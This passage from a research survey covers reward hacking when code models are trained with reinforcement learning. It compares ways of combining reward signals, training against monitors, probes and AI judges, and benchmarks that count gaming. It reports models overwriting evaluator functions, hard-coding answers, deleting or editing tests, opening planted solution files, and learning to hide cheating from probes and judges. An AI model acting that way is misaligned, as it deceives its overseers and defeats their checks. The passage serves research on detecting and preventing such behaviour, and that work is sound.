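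Taking the minimum removes this trade. The policy can raise its reward only by improving the lowest score, so exploiting one biased judge gains nothing once another signal is the lowest. But the scores must be on comparable scales, and one badly designed or unusually strict signal can control the whole reward. Noise also matters more. If three scores have the same true value and independent normal errors, their minimum averages 0.85 standard deviations below that value.

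Requiring every check to pass sets a clear standard, but a near miss then scores the same as a complete failure, so more of the hard tasks give GRPO nothing to learn from. Maximising one signal while the others stay above a threshold gives a more informative score to the programs that meet the thresholds. The choice of thresholds then matters a great deal, as the last two rows of the table show, and the policy earns no reward for improving a constrained quality beyond its threshold.

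Masud and colleagues found that research on training models for software tasks commonly combined signals in a fixed weighted sum, but few papers explicitly described putting the signals on a common scale first. They recommend treating correctness as a constraint that other rewards cannot offset. One method they describe, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only when the program runs successfully. They also ask researchers to report how much their results depend on the weights, and to measure what each signal adds to real performance, not just to the combined reward.

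### When one signal drowns out the others

The weights in a sum can be misleading, because a signal's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within a group of attempts. Suppose half of a group pass the tests, earning a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A judge adds a score out of 100 that is unrelated to the test results and has a standard deviation of 10. With tests alone, passing raises an attempt's GRPO advantage by 2. With the sum, passing raises it by only about 0.1, even though both signals have a weight of 1.

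*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying GRPO's normalisation to each reward separately, adding the results, with any weights, and then rescaling the totals across the whole batch of tasks. In the example, passing the tests would again have about as much influence as the judge's score.

Normalising each reward separately also preserves distinctions that are lost when the rewards are summed first. Suppose a group has two attempts, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one attempt fails both. Ordinary GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other attempt passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. With separate normalisation, passing both checks gives twice the advantage of passing one.

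The method can also amplify noise. If a judge scores every attempt between 0.80 and 0.82, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes those differences count as much as a pass or fail on the tests. Leaving out the division caused a different problem in experiments by Liu and colleagues. A small model trained that way to call software tools made more accurate calls but never produced the required format.

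Normalisation also doesn't prevent training from favouring the easiest reward. In training on maths problems, a policy received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, it reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness initially fell. Halving the weight on length made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on a difficult maths competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

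Liu and colleagues also trained a coding model on three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward given only when every test passed, and a reward for running without errors. On one set of competition problems, GDPO and the ordinary sum both passed 65.6% of test cases. GDPO left compilation or runtime errors in 2.5% of programs, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary sum, and 15.8% of its answers were too long, compared with 19.3%. GDPO therefore balanced the rewards better, but these results are not evidence about hidden defects, because the evaluation used the same kinds of automatic check as the training.

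### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Early experiments on combining signals used ensembles, groups of reward models trained for the same job. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five models on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. A larger "gold" model stood in for human preferences, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the five models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

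To see how the rules differ, suppose an answer that fools one of the five members scores 9 from that member and 1 from each of the others, while an honest answer scores 2 from each of the five.

| Rule | Answer that fools one member | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −2.5 | 2 |

The mean ranks the faulty answer higher, while the other two rules rank the honest one higher. Coste and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, using the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but using either cautious rule did not. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A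 single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, which noticeably reduced the gain.

This set-up favoured ensembles, because the gold model's preferences defined quality and the added mistakes were random. Human labels may consistently overvalue some feature, and every member of an ensemble can learn that preference from them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and tested how much it matters whether members share a pretraining run. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models.

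Ensembles of reward models did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. In a task of summarising online posts, an evaluator preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model to the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Reward models that shared pretraining also overrated one another's top choices.

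Separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that all members rewarded. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had that format. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A penalty for disagreement does not prevent these habits, because the members agree.

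Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for averages. As the number n of independently drawn reward models grows, the policy trained on their mean reward approaches the one trained on their long-run average reward. If that long-run average equals the true reward, the effect of individual errors disappears at a rate of about 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more of them makes the reward more consistent but not more accurate, and the policy converges on the biased preference.

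### Training on a signal or holding it out

A developer with an additional signal can use it in the reward or keep it to check the results. We can compare the two choices by adding a second scorer, whose error is independent and equally large, to the earlier example of selecting the best of 100 programs by a noisy score.

| Selection uses | Winner's true quality | Scorer 1 reports | Scorer 2 reports |
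|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 only | 1.77 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| The average of both | 2.05 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

Using both scorers produces a better program, but both then overestimate its quality by about 1, and because they agree, the developer can't see the error. If the developer holds out scorer 2, the gap between the two scores reveals the overestimate. Training involves the same tradeoff, with the added risk that the policy will learn the second scorer's weaknesses. Once a held-out signal is used in training, a rise in its score could come from better code, more successful gaming or both, and the developer needs a fresh signal to tell which.

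A held-out signal must also have different errors from the reward. If half of each scorer's error variance comes from a common source, selecting on scorer 1 gives a winner that scorer 2 rates at 2.66, well above its true quality of 1.77. In practice, Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking with an evaluator that had not learned from the same human comparisons as the reward models than with one that had.

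A signal left out of the reward formula can still shape the model if developers use it to guide training. If a developer runs 50 training experiments and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that choice favours runs that exploit the signal. Rewriting the reward whenever the score falls has a similar effect over time. Developers can limit this by checking the signal rarely, or by keeping a second set of hidden tests for a final check.

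A developer can decide which signals to hold out of training partly by their cost and speed. Expert review is slow, so it suits occasional checks. A cheap test that would teach the policy something important may do more good in training, provided the developer can write new tests of the same behaviour to hold out. Holding out every strong signal would make the results easier to measure, but the policy would then have to learn from the weaker ones.

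### Do more scorers give the policy more to exploit?

Adding a scorer to a weighted sum often gives the policy more to exploit, because each scorer has its own weaknesses. A new judge that overvalues long explanations, for example, creates a new way to gain points. If programs must instead pass every check, adding a fixed check can only reduce the set of accepted programs, so any program that fools the larger system would also have fooled the smaller one. That guarantee fails if the new check changes the environment, for example by leaving its tests in a folder that the policy can read. The new check may also reject correct programs, which can make honest success rarer and cheating more attractive.

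Besides adding checks, a training system could borrow some procedures from courts, which have long had to reach verdicts when any participant may be mistaken or dishonest. For example, an agent given an impossible task or a faulty test could appeal instead of having to choose between failing and cheating. It would have to supply evidence that a separate verifier could easily check, such as a command showing that a required file is missing. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated less when they could flag a faulty task and stop, which gives this idea some support.

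If appeals carry no penalty, an agent might appeal whenever a task is hard. The developer could require the agent to state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, and apply a penalty of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, stating 90% brings an average penalty of 0.57, while stating 30% brings 0.21. Since an agent could avoid this penalty by never appealing, the developer would also need to include some tasks known to be broken and penalise the agent for not appealing them.

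A verifier could also use an archive of past exploits to write new tests for each variation, so that old tricks stop earning reward. But it might invent unreasonable requirements, leading the policy to write needlessly defensive code or making the task impossible. Requiring the verifier to justify each test from the task description, and letting the agent challenge it, would limit this risk.

The system could also ask the model to confess after each attempt, and reward it for accurately reporting any shortcuts. The developer would have to keep that reward separate from the task reward. Otherwise, the model could learn to take shortcuts to earn the reward for reporting them. Comparing confessions with the verifier's findings would reveal what each misses, and a stronger verifier or a person could settle the disagreements.

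These procedures make cheating harder, but the final verifier can still be wrong, and the policy still trains on the reward the whole system produces. The system also cannot supply information about what the user wanted if nobody provided it. The most dangerous case is a shortcut that the verifier misses and the model does not report, because there is then no disagreement to trigger a review.

Random audits, the remaining safeguard, are a weak deterrent by themselves. If reviewers audit 2% of attempts and always recognise a cheat, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the normal reward for cheating to earn less, on average, than an honest failure. Audits are more useful as a held-out measurement. In a training step of 25,000 trajectories, a 2% audit covers 500, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. If 1% of all attempts contained a cheat that every other check missed,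 the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

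## What happens when models are trained on several signals

Only a training run can show how well a combination of checks holds up, because the policy adapts to whatever checks the developer chooses.

### Tests combined with a behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon* describes such a run on repository-repair tasks. Tests supplied the reward, and a monitor examined how the model had reached its answer. It received a log of each trajectory's commands, network requests, version-history operations, files opened and edited, and final patch. It compared the log with a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. Each pattern specified the evidence to look for, the information the behaviour could leak, and how to respond. When a trajectory matched a high-risk pattern, the software penalised individual tokens instead of the whole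 trajectory.

The Qwen team kept adding to the list during training. After each stretch, it sampled trajectories from the current policy, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts in them, and any that recurred went onto the list for the next stretch.

The table compares an unmonitored baseline with the model trained under the monitor, as percentages of all attempts. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

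| Benchmark | Passed with a detected shortcut | Passed without one | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 → 0.70 | 36.49 → 64.98 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 → 0.84 | 50.73 → 66.33 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61 → 0.13 | 33.43 → 50.27 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 28.57 → 0.56 | 40.22 → 60.53 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Late in the unmonitored run, passes without a detected shortcut fell sharply. A developer who looked only at the test results would still conclude that the monitor had made the model worse.

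The rise from 40.22% to 60.53% came from the monitored model working without detected shortcuts far more often. The monitor flagged 1.31% of its attempts, compared with 37.76% of the baseline's. Unflagged attempts did not pass more often, with a pass rate of about 61% for the monitored model and 65% for the baseline. This comparison may be unfair to the monitored model, because the baseline may have taken shortcuts mostly on harder tasks, which would leave easier ones among its unflagged attempts.

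A more serious problem is that the monitor used in training also defines these measures. A pass that uses a shortcut not on the list counts as clean. Training against the monitor discourages the listed patterns, so the measures would improve whether the policy started debugging honestly or cheated in some other way. But at least part of the improvement is probably real, because undetected shortcuts would have to account for a third of the monitored model's clean passes to cancel the gain, assuming the baseline had none.

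An independent check would need evidence that never influenced the list of patterns. Developers could run both models in an environment with no network access and no copy of the fix, which would show how many tasks each can solve without retrieving an answer. They could also have people or a separately built detector check a random sample of unflagged passes, with the model's identity hidden. New hidden tests would help less, because a copied fix may be correct and pass them too.

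Beam's developers combined signals in a similar way, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They tested each patch in a separate environment so that changes the agent made to its own environment could not carry over into the verifier. An AI judge then examined every passing submission and gave detected hacks a reward of zero. Other judges examined groups of attempts, for example to find out whether a task that every attempt had failed was hard or broken.

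A detected hack that receives zero reward scores the same as an honest failure. Unless detection is perfect, cheating on a task the policy cannot solve therefore still earns more reward on average than failing honestly. If the judge catches 90% of hacks, penalizing each detected hack by more than about 11% of the normal reward would remove that advantage.

### Training a code writer against a test writer

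A monitor catches shortcuts the model takes while working, but not ordinary bugs that the tests miss. Researchers have trained a second model to find those bugs by writing new tests during the run. The danger is that the second model writes invalid tests that correct code will fail, such as a test with the wrong expected answer.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the same model against each other. For each task, one copy writes eight candidate programs. The other reads each candidate and writes eight suites of five tests aimed at its weaknesses. Each test is an input and a predicted answer.

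The software then runs every test on a reference solution. A test is valid if it runs, does not repeat another test in the suite, and its expected answer matches the reference solution's. If only the expected answer is wrong, the software corrects it and uses the test on the candidate, but the test writer gets no credit for validity. The system also stores the tests that earlier candidates failed in a "Mistake Book", and removes them once the code writer reliably passes them.

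Let H be the share of stored tests that a candidate passes, N the share of new tests it passes, and V the share of new tests that are valid. The rewards are

- code writer: ½(H + N)
- test writer: αV + (1 − α) · ½(H − N + 1)

where α sets the importance of validity. If there are no stored tests yet, the code writer's reward is N, and 1 − N replaces the second half of the test writer's formula.

Suppose a candidate passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The code writer receives a reward of 0.6. With α = 0.5, the test writer receives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. If it had written five valid but trivial tests that the candidate passed, it would receive 0.70. If every predicted answer were wrong but the candidate still passed 40% of the corrected tests, the test writer would receive 0.35.

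One task was to find all distinct triples of numbers with a given sum. A candidate program passed the human-written tests but sometimes returned the same triple twice. The test writer learned to try lists with many repeated numbers, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

The table shows average scores on three held-out benchmarks of short Python tasks. In the self-play version, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, and could not see the programs when writing the tests. The researchers added this restriction because a model that benefits from both roles could write easy tests for its own code.

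| Model size | Before training | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beat human-written tests at every model size, but by at most one point. Further experiments on the smallest model tested which parts mattered. Hiding the candidate program from the test writer lowered the average to 55.00, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78. Setting α = 0, which removes the reward for validity, made training unstable and left the test writer much worse at producing valid tests that caught bugs. With α = 1, it produced trivial tests.

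An earlier method, CURE, uses one model for both jobs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the temptation to write easy tests by rewarding programs only for passing tests supplied with the task. Each generated test earns a reward that depends on a group of sampled programs:

- If it accepts every program that passes all the supplied tests, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects.
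- If it rejects any of those programs, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts.

Suppose 6 of 16 programs pass all the supplied tests and 10 do not. A generated test that accepts all 6 and rejects 7 of the other 10 scores +7. One that rejects a correct program and accepts 3 wrong ones scores −3. A trivial test that accepts everything scores 0, as does an impossible one that rejects everything.

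This reward relies on the supplied tests to identify correct programs. If a defective program passes them, a generated test that catches the defect appears to reject a correct program and cannot earn a positive reward. CURE may therefore discourage tests that would fill gaps in the supplied suite. It still raised the accuracy of its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by 5.3%, and by 9.0% when the generated tests were used to choose among several programs.

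*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains one model for both jobs, but teaches test writing in two stages. In the first stage, a test earns 1 if the reference solution produces the test's predicted output and the test does not copy an example from the task. Otherwise it earns 0. In the second stage, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail. The wrong programs come from the model's recent attempts, so the tests target its current mistakes.

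Starting with the second stage did not work, because a weak model almost never produced a test that met both conditions, so it had nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues moved to the second stage once about 75% of tests were correct, which took 200 training steps for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one.

Programs again earn reward only from the supplied tests. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on two benchmarks, TACO and LiveCodeBench. It gives results for a single attempt and for the attempt, out of 16 or 32, that passed the largest number of the model's own tests.

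| Trained to write | TACO, single attempt | TACO, chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench, single attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.63 | 5.78 | 14.38 | 22.00 |
| Programs only | 11.16 | 11.92 | 18.53 | 21.05 |
| Tests only | 7.85 | 15.35 | 15.95 | 23.26 |
| Both | 12.31 | 20.52 | 20.63 | 27.47 |

On TACO, training the model only to write programs barely improved its ability to choose among its answers. Training it to write both programs and tests improved this ability most, and also slightly improved its single attempts. The generated tests were never used to reward the programs, so a more varied reward cannot explain the better single attempts. Practice in finding bugs probably helped the model avoid writing them.

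Xu and colleagues also prove when such tests can be trusted to choose a program. Let δ be the rate at which a valid test exposes a wrong program (for the wrong program that is hardest to expose), and α the rate at which tests expect a wrong answer. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) · e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

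provided δ exceeds α. With 16 programs, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the bound is about 9% for 64 tests. For 16 tests it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

All three methods depend on a trusted reference solution or trusted tests, which may contain errors. In a large repository, where several behaviours may be acceptable, tests that match the reference could reject good alternatives. The experiments covered only short functions and competition problems, which usually have one correct output for each input.

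### Penalising detected cheating

To compare ways of discouraging cheating, researchers need a loophole they can monitor exactly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) builds one from LeetCode programming problems. The task description says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. The model's code can replace this function by defining another with the same name, but the model isn't told this. A pass earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5.

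A first round of experiments, in December 2025, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on this loophole, with three runs per condition. Before training, the model tried to replace the evaluator in only 0.09% of answers. Without intervention, the model learned to cheat within about 100 steps in every run, and the final models cheated on 79% of problems.

The benchmark compared two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracted as many points as a correct answer earned, while screening removed flagged attempts from the update altogether. The monitors were

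- an exact one, which knew whether each attempt had cheated
- versions of it with randomly flipped verdicts, which were right 90% or 70% of the time
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- an AI judge that read the submitted code.

With the exact monitor, cheating fell to about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, so stopping the cheating did not have to reduce coding ability. Less accurate monitors did reduce coding ability, because they punished or discarded honest work. At the same monitor accuracy, screening preserved 2.3 points more coding ability than penalties, but cheating emerged in more runs.

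Screening removes successful cheats from training, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer honest failure to cheating. It also keeps attempts that replace the evaluator but also solve the problem, so related behaviour can still spread. When a monitor flags too much, few attempts remain, and any cheat it misses has a large influence on the update.

The AI judge was right only about half the time during training, but penalties based on it gave some protection because it caught most of the cheating. The probe did better, and the model never learned to cheat in runs with a probe-based penalty. The benchmark also tested using a prompt to encourage cheating during training and then removing it, in the hope that the model would not cheat without it. This worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

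Later results were less encouraging. Wong and colleagues used ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long, and the policy learned to cheat in most runs with a penalty from a probe or an AI judge. One likely reason is that the earlier probe had learned from examples of this particular loophole, while the new one learned from other kinds of data. A developer who does not yet know which loophole the policy will find would also have to train the probe on other kinds of data.

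### Random and systematic monitor errors

The simulated monitors, whose errors were random, did as well as or better than real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. A calculation with the benchmark's rewards shows why. If a random-error monitor is right 90% of the time and a flag subtracts 3 points, a cheating attempt earns 3.5 when the monitor misses it and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt averages about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of problems. The two averages are equal if the model solves 20%, which is roughly its rate at the start of training. If the monitor is right 70% of the time, honest attempts earn more only if the model solves more than 60%.

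If an AI judge is also right 90% of the time but always accepts one style of cheating, every attempt in that style earns 3.5 points. Training can then reinforce the style, no matter how rare it was at first.

Work on other verifiers supports the same conclusion. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on an exact verifier with training on versions with a fault in one scoring stage. Training on one of the over-generous versions reduced the true reward in every replication, and training on another caused an even larger drop.

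In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. Four AI judges were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once the policy trained against them. Models trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

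### When penalties lead to concealment

Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising what a monitor sees can teach a model to hide it. Wong and colleagues' experiments help show when this happens.

Whether a model learns to hide its cheating depends partly on how much of the reward comes from the monitor. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, so training put little pressure on the model to hide it. Heavier penalties suppressed more of the cheating but also led to more evasion. In the most extreme setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight. The policy then learned mainly to satisfy the probe, and 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that passed it.

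The outcome also depends on what the model can learn from a flag. With probes, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes. Once cheating was common, the model's internal representations shifted in ways that made the probe less accurate. Screening prevented this shift, presumably because discarding an attempt gives the model no direct reward for fooling the probe. The model could still exploit the probe's original mistakes, however, and screening did not help with AI judges.

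Task difficulty also affected cheating. Replacing some of the hard problems raised the starting solve rate from 20% to 49%. The share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat then dropped from 100% to 60%, and cheating appeared about 70 steps later on average.

A second judge from another company may also miss the concealed cheating. In three runs that used Qwen3 235B as the training judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30–34% on the same answers. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed accurate. But a developer who used one of these three as a held-out signal would have missed much of the same cheating.

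A model cannot evade an exact monitor, but developers have one only for loopholes they already know about. For other loopholes, they need a check that does not depend on how the submission looks. In this benchmark, running the original tests in a separate process would have exposed every cheat, whatever explanation came with it.

### Must verifiers keep changing?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that verifiers must change along with the models they train. The team's own experience gives this some support. Its static judges of web pages rewarded increasingly long code until the team replaced them with a judge that operated the page. The team's coding model also kept finding shortcuts after they had closed the obvious ones. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' policy learned a second trick soon after they blocked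 the first.

*The Verification Horizon* compares an updated monitor only with no monitor at all. This shows that the monitor as a whole changed the model's behaviour, but not that the updates were necessary. Testing that would require training one model with the original list of patterns throughout and another with the final list from the start. If the final list worked as well as the updated one, the benefit would come from a more complete list, not from changing the list during training.

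Results from Code-A1 suggest that continually changing the tests adds little in short runs. After training its 1.5-billion-parameter version, Code-A1 used the resulting test writer to produce a fixed suite and trained a new code writer on it. The new model averaged 56.75, compared with 56.95 from live competition and 56.23 from human-written tests. Most of the small advantage over human-written tests therefore came from better tests, though producing them took a round of competition.

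A fixed AI judge can also keep its reliability throughout a run. The stronger judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used did not become less reliable as the policy improved, although their panel rejected 19–28% of the criteria the judge newly credited on science questions.

Wong and colleagues' results fall in between. They trained a new probe on examples from three runs in which the model had cheated, then repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor. The model did not learn to cheat in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs that presented the tasks in a different order, but the model's representations shifted at least as much in these runs as they had with the original probe. Updating the probe once was enough to suppress cheating for the length of the experiment, but the shift suggests that the probe might not have kept working much longer.

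The Qwen team's claim is therefore best read as a prediction about long training runs and successive generations of models. Developers should expect to revise an imperfect verifier at some point, but how often has to be measured. An exact verifier would need revising only if the task changed.

Updating the list also has drawbacks. A reviewer who adds only recurring patterns will miss rare shortcuts, and a longer list may penalise legitimate work. For example, programmers often read a project's history to learn why its code looks as it does, and a broad rule against searching that history would discourage this. A trajectory that counted as clean under the old list may also count as cheating under the new one, so developers have to rescore old trajectories with the new list to compare models over time.

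### Several kinds of signal or one better one?

None of these experiments separates the benefit of using different kinds of signal from the benefit of using a better one. The Qwen team's monitor was a different kind of signal from the tests, but it also had much more information because it had access to the whole trajectory. Tests alone might have worked as well if the team had removed every copy of the fix from the environment. Code-A1 added more tests rather than a different kind of signal.

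Several results show how much a single signal can be improved without adding others. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced gaming by switching from a judge that agreed with their panel 76–82% of the time to one that agreed 92% of the time. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies, with a reward that encouraged it to invent details. A basic AI judge did nothing to stop this. A stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging, combined with easier tasks, reduced the rate of invention by 86 percentage points. Removing either the stronger judge or the lower threshold undid much of the improvement.

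The comparison of real and simulated monitors comes closest to isolating the effect of diversity, because it shows that the pattern of errors matters even when accuracy is the same. Diverse signals might likewise be harder to fool consistently, but the simulated errors were perfectly random, which no real combination of verifiers can achieve. The three held-out judges, for example, came from different developers but still lost accuracy on the same answers.

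A direct test would train the same starting model on the same tasks with several different rewards:

1. the original tests
2. a stronger test suite
3. the original tests and an AI judge
4. the original tests and two AI judges from different companies
5. the original tests, an AI judge and a monitor that reads the trajectory.

The researchers would adjust the second to fifth rewards so that all four had the same rates of wrongly passing and wrongly rejecting the starting model's programs, and would give every run the same amount of computation. They would then measure all five models with hidden tests and expert reviews not used in training. If the fifth model had fewer defects and shortcuts than the second, diverse evaluation would have helped beyond its effect on initial accuracy. If the fourth did no better than the third, the second judge would have added cost but no protection. Each condition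 would need many runs, because Wong and colleagues found that runs with identical settings could end with almost no cheating or with a model that cheated most of the time.

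## How much gaming remains, and what it leads to

The amount of gaming that researchers find in finished models depends on how they look for it. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the loophole was known in advance, so a program could count every cheat. In ordinary coding work, someone has to infer from the submitted code, the test results or the log whether the model cheated.

### Three detectors compared with human review

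*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of making that inference. The researchers gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each problem came in a folder with a file for the answer, the tests and the script that runs them, and the agent could read or change anything in it. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They looked for programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, for changes to the test files, and for programs that an AI judge classed as gaming. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

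Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven had gamed the tests, for example by storing answers, and three relied on a rule of thumb that does not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Three other rule-of-thumb programs, all by Claude Code, passed every hidden test because those tests came from the same unrepresentative collection as the visible ones. If 90% of the large inputs in a collection have the answer 0, a program that prints 0 for every large input will pass five hidden tests that use large inputs from that collection 59% of the time.

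The file check flagged only Google's Gemini CLI. Five times the agent deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently as routine cleanup. Once it edited the script to remove the time limit, but the program it submitted was correct. The check found behavior a developer would want to know about, but no undeserved passes.

The judge, GPT-5, did best. It read only the problem and the final program. Among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, it missed two of the 12 confirmed cases and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. Because the judge could not see the tests, it mistook a program written to match the wrong answer for an honest mistake. On problems with clear instructions and valid tests, it missed no confirmed case, and the hidden tests added nothing to its verdicts.

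That comparison overstates the accuracy of all three detectors, because people reviewed only the flagged submissions and a small sample of the rest. A gaming program that every detector missed would probably count as honest. Contest programs are also short, and detection seems to be harder on more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on such tasks, compared with their own 1%, and that judges did much worse on the repository tasks in *ImpossibleBench* than on its contest problems.

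The rates depend on what counts as gaming. On 145 clear problems, each agent stored answers or altered the tests in about 1–2% of attempts. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, also submitted rule-of-thumb programs in 20.7% of attempts. Counting these raises its rate from about 2% to about 23%. On the nine remaining problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. For one, any pair of numbers that met a condition should have passed, but the test accepted only a pair beginning with 20250126. The agents stored answers on two to four of these nine problems, and a user might well forgive this.

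### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Gaming is harder to recognise when the submitted program looks like ordinary code and the agent has altered nothing. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from machine-learning tasks. An agent writes a program that predicts a value from 50 measurements, and tries to get the best score on a public test set that contains a planted shortcut. The researchers also score the program on a hidden set without the shortcut.

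In one task, several records come from the same source, such as one device, and each source has its own fixed offset. The measurements account for about 40% of the variation in the target, the offset for another 40%, and noise for the rest. A program that predicts from the measurements, as intended, can explain about 40%. One that also looks up a device's other records can explain up to 80% on the public set, but the lookup doesn't help on new devices. In the second task, the public test set contains near-copies of training records. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any score reliably above 50% comes from fitting the public labels.

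Seven agents produced 1,258 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which could see the hidden scores, judged each run. The two judges classed an average of 57.1% of runs as gaming and agreed on 93.6% of runs. A third judge from another company, GLM-5.2, classed 59.5% as gaming.

People agreed with the judges less often. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 human verdicts, mostly on cases they expected to be difficult. With the unclear ones excluded, each judge matched the human verdict on 19 of 25. When the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human one on 18 of 23, which is hardly better. The sample is small and weighted toward hard cases, so it doesn't estimate the judges' accuracy on typical runs. It does show that a second judge's agreement adds little assurance on difficult cases, where a developer would want it, as the earlier results on correlated errors would suggest.

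Some of the disagreement may come from the definition. The judges had to count a submission as gaming if it did well on the public set for reasons that failed on the hidden one, even if ordinary optimisation had led to it. Yet using a device's past records is sensible if the same devices will appear again, and the basic instructions did not say otherwise. Half of the runs added a rule against relying on leaks, duplicates or overlapping sources, so their results are more informative. The gaming rate was still 54.0% in those runs, compared with 60.2% without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, as its rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed slightly more often under the rule, though this could be chance.

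### Shortcuts planted in real tasks

Researchers can measure gaming without a judge by planting a shortcut and recording whether the agent takes it, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did with puzzle games. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied this method to 89 realistic tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a database or compiling old software. They added a folder named "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests, and logged every access to these files. Each of five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

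| Model | No warning | Told to avoid vulnerabilities | Told of a possible leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
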